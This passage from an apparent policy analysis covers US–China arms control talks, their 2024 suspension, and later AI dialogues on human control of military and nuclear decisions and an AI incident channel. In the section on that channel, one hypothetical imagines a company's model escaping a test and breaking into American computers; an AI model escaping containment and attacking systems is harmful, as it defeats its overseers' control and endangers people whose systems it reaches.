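| Strategic risk | "Practical measures" in several domains, including nuclear and outer space | Absent |
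| Arms race | Avoiding an "unconstrained" one | Absent |
| Outer space | One of the domains of strategic risk | Outer space security |
| Nonproliferation | Mentioned in general terms | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; export control |
| The five recognized nuclear-weapon states | Absent | Cooperation among them |
| Nuclear security | Absent | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Absent | Compliance with both conventions |
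| Conventional arms | Absent | "Regular arms control" |
| The wider relationship | Open communication; managed competition | Mutual respect; each other's security interests |
| AI | Absent | Absent |

The two lists overlap only on outer space and nonproliferation. The American list is mostly about China's growing arsenal, while the Chinese list is mostly about multilateral treaties and forums and doesn't mention China's own nuclear forces.

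The Chinese Foreign Ministry doesn't seem to have a habit of leaving AI out of its readouts when Sun discusses it. The ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2023), on Sun's August 2023 meeting with UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu, lists AI among their subjects, along with cybersecurity and outer space. Its *China and the UK Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2024), on Sun's September 2024 talks with a British official, also lists AI. Both readouts have the same format as the one on the US talks, a single sentence listing subjects.

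Two readouts are a small sample, and the ministry may be more guarded about talks with Washington. Its list of subjects begins with "including", so it may be incomplete. The American phrase "multiple domains" could also cover AI.

American officials had a reason to raise AI at the consultations. In a June 2023 speech, Deccan Herald reported, Sullivan offered China arms control talks and sought a global accord on keeping a human in any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House seems to have kept that subject for Sullivan. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites a New York Times report that the Woodside summit set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command, and that Sullivan would instead keep discussing it with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Stewart and Sun probably discussed AI briefly or not at all.

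### Three American proposals

At the November meeting, the United States proposed missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline, and steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) attributes this list to US officials.

Launch notification is the simplest of the three. Each country would tell the other before testing a long-range ballistic missile, so the other country's officers on duty would expect the missile when their satellites or radars detected it. Without a warning, they would have only minutes to work out from its path whether it was a test or an attack. Notification wouldn't limit the number of missiles or tests on either side.

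Stewart described launch notification as a minimal step and pointed out that China already has a similar agreement with Russia. Beijing therefore seems unlikely to object to the practice itself, although it obviously trusts Moscow more. *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties* (Gupta, 2024) notes that the United States was about to deploy a new launcher for intermediate-range missiles in the region. Chinese officials could easily have seen an American request for openness about missiles at that time as one-sided.

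A hotline would have had a more familiar problem, since the PLA had often declined calls on the existing link.

### What Beijing answered

The Chinese delegation said little about any of this at the meeting. A senior US official told Reuters the next day that it had been constructive to meet, but that the talks weren't "substantive" because that word "implies more of a back-and-forth than occurred". The Chinese side had not responded in substance on its nuclear doctrine, policies or budget, and the two sides had not agreed to meet again.

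Stewart was somewhat more patient. On 8 February 2024 she conceded that "we didn't see much substantive progress", but said it was unrealistic to expect any from a first meeting after so many years, Kuramitsu reported. In the April interview with the Arms Control Association, she said both delegations had asked questions, but China couldn't answer many of hers and had brought no proposals of its own. China had not taken up launch notification.

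China did make a proposal in February 2024, when Sun called for an agreement on no first use, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless another country uses them first. China has long made this promise on its own. According to a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia, China wanted the largest nuclear powers to negotiate such a treaty among themselves first.

Stewart was willing to discuss the idea but doubted that China's promise matched its conduct. She asked how the promise fit with China's rapid nuclear buildup, and why China seemed to be developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack when it had said in 2019 that it didn't need to. Liang and Kuramitsu report that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state above Stewart, told senators in May that she knew of a specific Chinese proposal but that other US agencies would have to consider it.

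American officials complained that China had given no "substantive response" to their three measures. That seems accurate, but the United States hadn't publicly given a substantive response to China's proposal either. Each government had proposed steps that would be harder for the other to accept than for itself. China had about 500 warheads at the time, compared with roughly 3,700 in the US stockpile, and a smaller force depends more on an enemy not knowing where its weapons are. The United States protects allies partly by leaving open the possibility of using nuclear weapons first, so a no-first-use treaty would have required a much bigger change in its policy than in China's.

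Neither side's public offer included AI. In the April interview, Stewart discussed the Political Declaration at some length, including the risk that operators trust a machine's output too readily, but she didn't connect any of this to the talks with China.

### Dean's call for a human decision

A few weeks later, on 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, the principal deputy assistant secretary in Stewart's bureau, publicly raised AI and nuclear weapons with China in an online briefing for journalists in Asia. The U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) is the transcript.

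A Japanese journalist asked Dean whether the two countries had made progress in discussing military AI, and whether they might agree to limit it in nuclear command and control. Dean talked about the Political Declaration, which 54 other countries had joined by then. He didn't report any progress with China.

Dean made the call later in the briefing, when another journalist asked whether the speed of cyberattacks might change US policy on human decision-makers. He answered about nuclear weapons instead. He said the United States had committed that a decision to use them "would only be made by a human being", and that Britain and France had publicly made the same commitment. He added that "we would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", and suggested that all five recognized nuclear-weapon states could take it up together.

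The 2022 US nuclear policy review promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Dean's request was narrower, covering only the decision itself, so China could have made the statement Dean wanted and still used AI to detect missiles or suggest targets. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on both subjects, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people often misdescribe the US policy as keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether. McGuire expects AI to be very useful for early warning.

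One day earlier, the State Department had confirmed to Semafor that China had declined another round of arms control talks (Hammer, 2024, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*). Dean's bureau therefore had no meeting with China at which to request the statement he was asking for. The five nuclear-weapon states, however, were still holding expert talks under Russia's chairmanship, which may be why he mentioned them.

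### Whether officials also asked in private

American officials raised their position on nuclear launch decisions with China in private, but apparently not in the arms control consultations. The best evidence is a remark by Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's technology director, at a conference in June 2024. Asked about the AI talks held in Geneva that May, Chhabra said that China did not accept the American position, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper reported that Beijing had rejected it in Geneva.

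That evidence belongs in the third grade, "reported only by officials or the press". It is also weak because the direct quotations from Chhabra cover only the American position, while China's rejection appears in the reporter's words. Liang and Kuramitsu add that, before the Geneva talks, a US spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command would be a priority there.

Pranay Vaddi, who was the top arms control official at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the United States worked "for a couple of years" to get a similar statement from China, an effort that ended with the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024. So Dean's public call accompanied a longer private effort. Vaddi didn't specify which channels the United States used.

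It's less clear why China held out for so long. Lawfare suggests that the United States had little to trade because it had already made the promise on its own, and that Beijing may have distrusted the idea because Washington proposed it. China also had a broader formula, having supported human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021. SIPRI (2026) reports that China used the phrase again in its 2025 white paper on arms control. The phrase sounds more ambitious but lets China decide which systems are relevant.

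Neither explanation suggests that China wanted a computer to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, told the same June conference that China was reluctant to discuss limits on its arsenal but might talk about other nuclear subjects, including AI. China did discuss AI's role in nuclear weapons with the United States within five months.

### The suspension of July 2024

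China announced the suspension at a routine press conference on 17 July 2024. A reporter from China News Service, a state news agency, asked about American complaints that Beijing had declined a new round. Lin Jian, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, said the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan "over the past weeks and months", despite repeated protests. He said this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, so China had decided to "hold off discussion" on another round.

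In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Lin set a condition for returning to the talks, saying China would keep communicating on arms control if the United States respected its "core interests" and created the "necessary conditions". He didn't specify those conditions or whether they required an end to all arms sales.

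Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesperson, replied the same day that linking the talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability" and made an arms race more likely. He said the United States was still open to concrete measures to reduce risk. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, quotes the reply and lists the American decisions on Taiwan since the November meeting:

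- December 2023: approval of $300 million in military electronics and related support.
- February 2024: approval of another $75 million.
- April 2024: a law providing $2 billion in military financing.
- 5 June 2024: a possible sale of $300 million in F-16 parts.
- 18 June 2024: approval of $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking a target.

The two June packages fit Lin's reference to "past weeks", but they came too late to explain the original refusal. The State Department had reported that refusal on 1 May, and Jenkins repeated the report when questioned in the Senate on 15 May. If Taiwan was the reason from the start, earlier decisions must have caused the refusal, but China's embassy didn't mention them when Semafor asked. Its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, told the United States to stop its "megaphone diplomacy" and called on the countries with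 the largest arsenals to cut them substantially.

The American account is also incomplete, because officials never said publicly when they had offered a second meeting or exactly how China had replied. As late as April, Stewart said the details of further engagement still had to be worked out. Lin's wording also implies that the two sides had been discussing a new round until China stopped, which American officials might dispute.

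China probably had little interest in a second round on Washington's terms, and the arms sales gave it a public reason to suspend the talks and blame the United States. Sullivan had complained in June 2023 that Beijing wouldn't separate arms control from other disputes, so the link to Taiwan was no surprise. The suspension was still a step back from Woodside, where the presidents had agreed to continue working-level consultations on arms control and nonproliferation, according to the White House readout that Kuramitsu quotes.

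### Why the military channels stayed open

China didn't suspend its military talks that summer, even though the arms sales to Taiwan concerned the PLA more directly than Sun's department. Senior contacts and the defense policy talks went ahead in August and September. China cited arms sales when it refused a meeting of the two defense ministers in Vientiane, but the other defense channels continued.

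This was almost the reverse of August 2022. One possible reason is that both presidents had publicly promised to restore the military talks, so another break would have embarrassed Xi as well as Biden. A better explanation may be that China lost almost nothing by suspending the arms control consultations, because the United States wanted them much more than China did and the diplomats weren't meeting anyway.

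The suspension didn't keep nuclear weapons entirely out of the defense channels. Liang and Kuramitsu report that US officials confirmed nuclear concerns were on the agenda when Austin met Dong in Singapore that May. But the ministers also had to cover Taiwan and crisis communication, so their meeting was a poor substitute for a day of talks among specialists.

### Since 2024

The consultations have not resumed. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still gives November 2023 as the date of the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control. US and Chinese officials did meet quietly in 2026, on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, but those meetings don't seem to have revived the wider arms control agenda.

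There has been no visible progress on putting the principle of human control over nuclear weapons use into practice. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds that all five recognized nuclear-weapon states have endorsed some version of the principle. But they have not agreed on definitions or on limits to the use of AI in nuclear operations, and they have no active talks on either.

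The need for talks grew when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Trump wanted a replacement that included China. China had less reason to accept limits because it had more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

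On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen. They announced that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985 and that the five nuclear-weapon states repeated in January 2022. The Arms Control Association reports that the joint statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks.

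The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that it would be a significant outcome if the leaders committed to expert dialogues and gave clear directives to start them. The leaders made that commitment but announced no date, delegation or agenda, so it's unclear whether diplomats like Stewart and Sun would run the new dialogue or whether military officers would join.

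China may have softened its position slightly. Xi called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. However, Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". So Xi may have left the condition out of a friendly public statement without dropping it.

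The published accounts of the three-way statement don't connect nuclear risk with AI. Nuclear risk went to a new three-way dialogue, while AI remained a matter between Washington and Beijing. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described came from Trump's separate meeting with Xi the same day.

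## Where the two governments did discuss AI

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at a one-day meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and again during trade talks in New York in September 2026. The two presidents also discussed it at summits in both years. Diplomats, White House staff and economic officials ran the Geneva and New York talks, and no public account lists anyone from the Pentagon or the PLA as taking part.

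The presidents nevertheless touched on military uses of AI. The table has a separate grade for evidence that military uses were discussed, because it is often weaker than the evidence that AI came up at all.

| Talks | Leads | AI in general | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center; Yang Tao | Named in both readouts | Nuclear launch decisions, reported only by the press |
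| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden; Xi Jinping | Named in both readouts | Human control of nuclear use, named in both readouts |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent; He Lifeng | Named in the Chinese readout | No public trace |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Donald Trump; Xi | Named in both texts | No public trace |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump; Xi | Named in the Chinese readout | Human involvement, reported only by Bessent |

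### From Geneva to Lima

The Geneva meeting fulfilled the promise Biden and Xi had made at Woodside to hold talks on AI. Chhabra, of the National Security Council, and Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

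Neither country's defense establishment appears on those lists. The White House called its delegation "interagency", so someone from the Pentagon could have attended, but nothing suggests that anyone did. Pentagon officials had joined the American team at the arms control consultations six months earlier. The US government was therefore willing to add defense officials to a diplomatic delegation when it thought the subject required them.

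Neither government mentioned weapons in its account of the talks. The White House said the two sides discussed AI safety and risk management, and that the American side raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry also mentioned risks, but it added that AI has economic benefits, supported a leading role for the United Nations in governing the technology, and complained about US restrictions on China's AI sector.

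"Misuse" could include military use. Before the meeting, US officials told reporters that China was deploying AI in civilian, military and national security sectors in ways that harmed American security. The only evidence that the Geneva talks covered a specific military subject is the press report that China rejected the American position on nuclear launch decisions there. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

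In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House seems to have negotiated this statement, since two of its officials, Pranay Vaddi and Jake Sullivan, had worked on the subject. There is no public evidence that any of the negotiation took place through defense channels.

### AI joins the trade talks

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, with both defense ministers attending. Four months later, the two governments held what China calls their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations.

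That dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US delegation, accompanied by Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end, after the economic subjects.

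China's Commerce Ministry gave AI more prominence four days later. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), ministry spokesperson He Yadong calls the exchange the first of its kind under the trade mechanism and promises to follow up there. His description is accurate with that qualification, since Geneva had been a separate diplomatic meeting.

The American side seems to have arrived with the goal of creating a channel for AI incidents. Bessent concentrated on this, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). By the end of the week, the presidents had agreed to such a channel.

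### The two texts of September

Each government published a list of results after Xi's visit. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI alongside the one China's State Council published.

| Point | White House | State Council |
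|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Purpose | Views on risks and benefits | Views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two texts are much closer than the Woodside readouts were. The two governments described the purpose of the AI talks in nearly identical words. Both referred to the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted New York as the first.

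The two governments still disagreed about what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House had announced both leaders' agreement to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government kept writing "AI", both in its September text and after the Shenzhen summit in November. The difference is small, but it is a reason for caution when only Washington reports that the two presidents agreed on something.

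Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and incident channel among the eight outcomes the presidents agreed on. It reports the promised memorandum on crisis communication "in addition to" the eight, as something the two militaries had agreed on.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the detail about the memorandum to China's foreign ministry. In the same story, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the military dialogue and the crisis mechanisms as parts of one effort to make stability last. That may well have been the political aim. Within one week, the two governments promised a channel for AI incidents and better communication for military crises, but they published nothing explaining how the two would work together.

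### Who runs the dialogue, and whether it met in November

Bessent and He Lifeng almost certainly lead the AI dialogue. CCTV, China's state broadcaster, reported that they held the New York exchange on AI as "the respective leads" of the two sides. That phrase might describe only their roles in the trade talks, but the Commerce Ministry also placed the follow-up work under the trade mechanism.

China's foreign ministry led the Chinese team in Geneva but no longer seems to have that role. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. According to Beijing Daily, Mao suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it.

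It is less clear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent and Greer had a video call with He Lifeng on 6 November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) mentions the presidents' earlier agreements and China's "serious concern" about new US trade restrictions, but not AI. The officials may have discussed the coming round as part of those agreements, but the account suggests that AI was not the main subject of the call.

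Four days later Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. In the speech, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems.

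Most of this agenda concerns the models that AI companies build. The phrase about human judgment could include weapons, but Bessent did not mention any in the published extracts. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarizes the plan as sharing test methods and setting up direct alerts.

The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (凤凰网) reports in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that Xie called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture. It attributes all the plans for AI to Bessent. Phoenix also says Bessent hoped to build the alert channel with China, so the channel was probably not yet working seven weeks after the presidents had agreed to it.

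On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the round as upcoming. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published a list of delegates by early December.

The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, which would fit Bessent's remark that the summit would advance the dialogue. Officials may instead have met on the sidelines without announcing it, or missed the date. The first possibility seems most likely, because a formal session would have given both governments an easy result to publicize. Whichever happened, there is no evidence that defense officials took part.

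### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne carries the remarks, in which Bessent described the understanding in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
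- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first rule covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the moment of launching one.

Suppose a ship's defensive gun detects an incoming missile and fires automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first rule seems to forbid this unless a sailor's earlier decision to switch on the automatic mode counts as involvement. The second and third probably allow it. A drone that picks its own targets after a general has ordered the attack would probably satisfy the third rule but might break the second.

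Bessent was speaking on television and may not have meant to draw such distinctions. At one point he referred to what "it says" about both sides agreeing, which may have meant a written text or may have been only a turn of phrase. Neither government has published such a text.

The official Chinese account does not confirm the understanding. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account contains nothing about military decisions, operations or weapons.

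The readout also presents the sentence on AI as Xi's own view. Elsewhere it records that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so its drafters distinguished agreements from one leader's proposals. If the presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI, the drafters could have recorded it the same way.

The White House does not seem to have published the understanding either. Trump described it more loosely than Bessent did. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, Trump reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" and a shared interest in superintelligence, but said the two leaders had not discussed a specific definition. This was still a change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

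The understanding therefore belongs in the third evidence grade, "reported only by officials or the press", though it is still quite believable. China had already agreed in Lima to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and it has endorsed human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations, so agreeing to a general principle would have been a small concession for Xi. Beijing does not seem to have contradicted Bessent. The presidents probably agreed in conversation that humans should stay in charge, and Bessent then described this more precisely than either of them had.

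Bessent would be an unusual person to announce a rule for the armed forces, since the Treasury has no part in commanding them. But he had led the AI talks with China and traveled to Shenzhen with Trump. Neither defense minister appears in the published accounts of the understanding.

### "Major", "involved", and how anyone would know

Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Much depends on what "major" means. A missile strike on an air base is clearly a major action, and shooting down a single drone probably isn't. A cyberattack on a port or the jamming of a satellite might or might not count.

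A rule limited to major actions would leave out the small, fast encounters where the two sides need it more. Neither government was likely to let software start a war on its own. Software is more likely to act alone when, for example, an uncrewed boat swerves toward a destroyer or an air defense system misreads a patrol plane. An encounter like that may not count as major when it happens, but it could lead to something that does.

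"Involved" could also mean several things. An officer could approve each target, approve an operation and let software choose the targets, or only watch the attack on a screen and be able to stop it. If software proposes 100 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has 36 seconds for each. That officer is involved in every decision but has little chance of catching a mistake.

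Both presidents could have agreed in good faith without either military having to change anything, because existing policies may already satisfy a loose reading of such an agreement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it didn't require a person to approve every shot. China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons leaves out almost any weapon with a human supervisor.

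Neither country could easily check the other. As with drones at sea, radar shows what a weapon does but not who or what gave the order. Computer records might settle the question afterward, but only if the other side believed that nobody had altered them.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons has the same weakness. A promise like this can still be useful inside each government, because an official who opposes handing a decision to software can cite the president's position. It could also give the two militaries something to discuss, such as which decisions each reserves for a commander, which they could compare without revealing any code. As far as the public record shows, neither president told them to.

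Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The two governments could still agree on human control, but the US officials who discuss AI safety with China are also arguing with it about chips.

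### Would the incident channel cover a military accident?

The term "AI incidents" is broad enough to include a military accident. The September texts don't exclude the armed forces, and neither government has published a definition. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify an alert and what each side would tell the other.

Bessent's explanations suggest that he had civilian systems in mind. EconoTimes reports that he wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models", which sounds like the products of AI companies. The channel would clearly apply if a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and began breaking into American computers.

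A weapon failure is a harder case, especially when the military bought the software from a company. If a commercial model were helping steer a group of Chinese naval drones and they suddenly turned toward an American ship, the incident would involve both a Chinese model and an encounter between two militaries. It could fall under the AI channel, the existing defense telephone link, the unsigned crisis memorandum, or all three.

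The public statements don't identify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Several offices in each country could take the calls, but none of them commands ships. The Treasury led the negotiations for the United States, though the White House or the Commerce Department could also take the calls. In China, the job might go to He Lifeng's staff, the Commerce Ministry or the internet regulator.

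The route would therefore be slow. The Chinese commander would have to report the fault to Beijing, where the PLA would tell the civilian office that runs the channel. That office would alert its American counterpart, which would have to find the right people at the Pentagon. They would then warn the ship, which the drones might reach in only a few minutes. If somebody answered, a call between the two theater commanders would cut out most of these steps.

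Comparing the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", as Berkowitz reports some people have done, is a little misleading. The 1963 link between Washington and Moscow carried written messages by teleprinter, and its American terminal was in the Pentagon, where officers could quickly relate a message to what US forces were seeing. A channel run from an economic ministry would need a similar connection to the military to do the same job.

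A civilian channel might still work as a backup when the PLA declines to answer the Pentagon, since He Lifeng's staff already talk to Bessent's and have more reason than the PLA to keep talking. After the first hours of an incident, it could also help the two governments work out what went wrong with the software and whether the fault could recur elsewhere. Engineers and regulators may be better at that than naval officers.

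Both uses would require the PLA to share embarrassing information with civilians and then with Americans. The Pentagon would probably hesitate too, because warning an adversary that a weapon has malfunctioned also reveals how to defeat it. The country receiving the warning would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also blame its software. The warning would be more convincing if the two militaries had agreed beforehand on its contents, such as the position of the drones and the steps being taken to stop them.

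Trump and Xi could settle some of this at their next planned meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The simplest step would be for each government to name the office that answers and connect it to the officers who run the defense telephone link.

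## What explains the place of AI in the defense talks

The Pentagon twice asked the PLA to discuss AI, and both times the PLA refused to put it on the agenda. Gregory Allen disclosed this in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published in 2022, a few months before China cut off most military contacts. Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Pentagon office that helped the US armed forces adopt AI.

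Allen's account is the most direct evidence of why AI is missing from the defense talks, but it comes from only one side. He doesn't say when the Pentagon asked, through which channel, or what reason the PLA gave. The article predates the Woodside summit, so it can't show whether the Pentagon asked again afterward.

At least six explanations could account for the gap, and several may be partly right. The most likely answer combines two of them: the PLA's reluctance kept AI off the agenda before 2022, and the Pentagon had less reason to ask again after the presidents gave the subject to civilian officials.

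### Why the PLA might refuse

The PLA may distrust rules for managing crises and think that openness mainly helps the stronger side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021), Chinese officials argue that the PLA is the weaker force and that transparency could weaken it further, and they have resisted agreements that would limit its options. In *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* (2015), Zhou Bo, a PLA officer, writes that the US military needs visits and policy talks to monitor the PLA's rapid development, and that it is especially curious about nuclear, space and cyber capabilities. If this explanation is right, the PLA would likely avoid discussing AI and other subjects that reveal new capabilities, but accept talks about encounters that both sides can already see. That is roughly what has happened.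 In CSIS's *A Discussion on the Defense Department's 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024), Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defense for the region, described an "explicit refusal" to discuss China's military modernization and said space and cyber had the same problem. But Zhou publicly favored rules for military AI in 2020, so opinion within the PLA may be less uniform than its refusals suggest.

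Another motive, Allen suggests, is that the PLA would gain little from a private meeting at which Americans could ask about Chinese weapons. China already improves its reputation by calling for rules on military AI at the United Nations, and the United States already publishes a good deal about its own safety work. Some of the questions would be awkward because China's position papers of 2016 and 2018 supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and Chinese companies were exporting weapons they advertised as capable of lethal autonomy.

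### What US law forbids

Chinese officers often blame American law for the limits on military contact. Zhou wrote that nothing had done more lasting harm to the relationship than the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000. If the act kept AI out of the talks, we would expect the Pentagon to have avoided both AI and the other subjects on the act's list.

The relevant part is section 1201. In the text that the U.S. Congress passed in 1999, the secretary of defense may not authorize a military exchange or contact with the PLA if it would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects:

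- force projection
- nuclear operations
- advanced combined-arms and joint combat
- advanced logistics
- chemical and biological defense, and other capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction
- surveillance and reconnaissance
- joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare
- military space operations
- other advanced capabilities
- arms sales and military technology transfers
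- classified or restricted information
- access to a Pentagon laboratory

Search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations are exempt. Every year, the secretary has to certify to Congress whether any contact broke the rule.

The list doesn't name AI, but "other advanced capabilities" could easily include it. Section 1201 bans a contact only if it shows the PLA too much of what US forces can do and doing so creates a security risk. Discussing a listed subject is therefore not banned in itself, and whether a talk about AI would break the law depends on what the Americans reveal. The last column below is a judgment based on the law's wording, not an official ruling.

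| Possible topic | Nearest subject on the list | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Published US rules on human control of weapons | Other advanced capabilities | No |
| How to warn each other about a runaway drone | Other advanced capabilities | Probably not |
| General methods for testing military AI | Transforming warfare | Depends on the detail |
| Why a particular US drone malfunctioned | Surveillance and reconnaissance | Quite possibly |
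| Secret failure rates of a US targeting system | Classified information | Yes |

A talk about AI safety policy would mostly fall in the first two rows. The Pentagon's behavior supports this reading, since it has twice asked to discuss AI and has pressed for talks on nuclear weapons and space, both of which are on the list. The law is therefore a poor explanation for why AI was absent from the talks.

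Section 1201 may be more useful to the PLA as an excuse. Zhou pointed out that when Americans ask to discuss nuclear, space or cyber issues, PLA delegates can embarrass them by replying that their own law makes such discussions "inappropriate". He also complained that Washington applies the law selectively, and attributed this to the secretary's authority to waive it. The law contains no waiver clause, but the secretary decides what counts as inappropriate, which gives nearly the same freedom.

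The law could still make American officials cautious. A 2015 Air Force instruction published by the Federation of American Scientists sets out how to conduct visits with the PLA and identifies many sensitive topics. Few people in Washington have pushed to relax the restrictions. *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (Erickson, 2019) defends the law as an appropriate safeguard. *China's Relations with Foreign Militaries* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023) recommends that Congress build on the law by having the Pentagon report how it keeps the PLA from learning about US equipment and tactics indirectly. An American delegation could comfortably explain its published AI policy but might not discuss anything beyond it.

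### Whether the presidents gave AI to civilians

The texts of the Woodside agreement suggest that the presidents meant AI to have its own track, and economic officials now run the AI dialogue. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy there, stressed the importance of approval from the top in China. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "green light from the top" lets Chinese officials start talking. By the same logic, PLA officers without such approval would have good reason to avoid the subject.

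The American government divided the work in a similar way. The State Department's arms control bureau was already handling diplomacy on military AI, as the Arms Control Association noted, so the Pentagon officials who met the PLA could leave the subject to the bureau.

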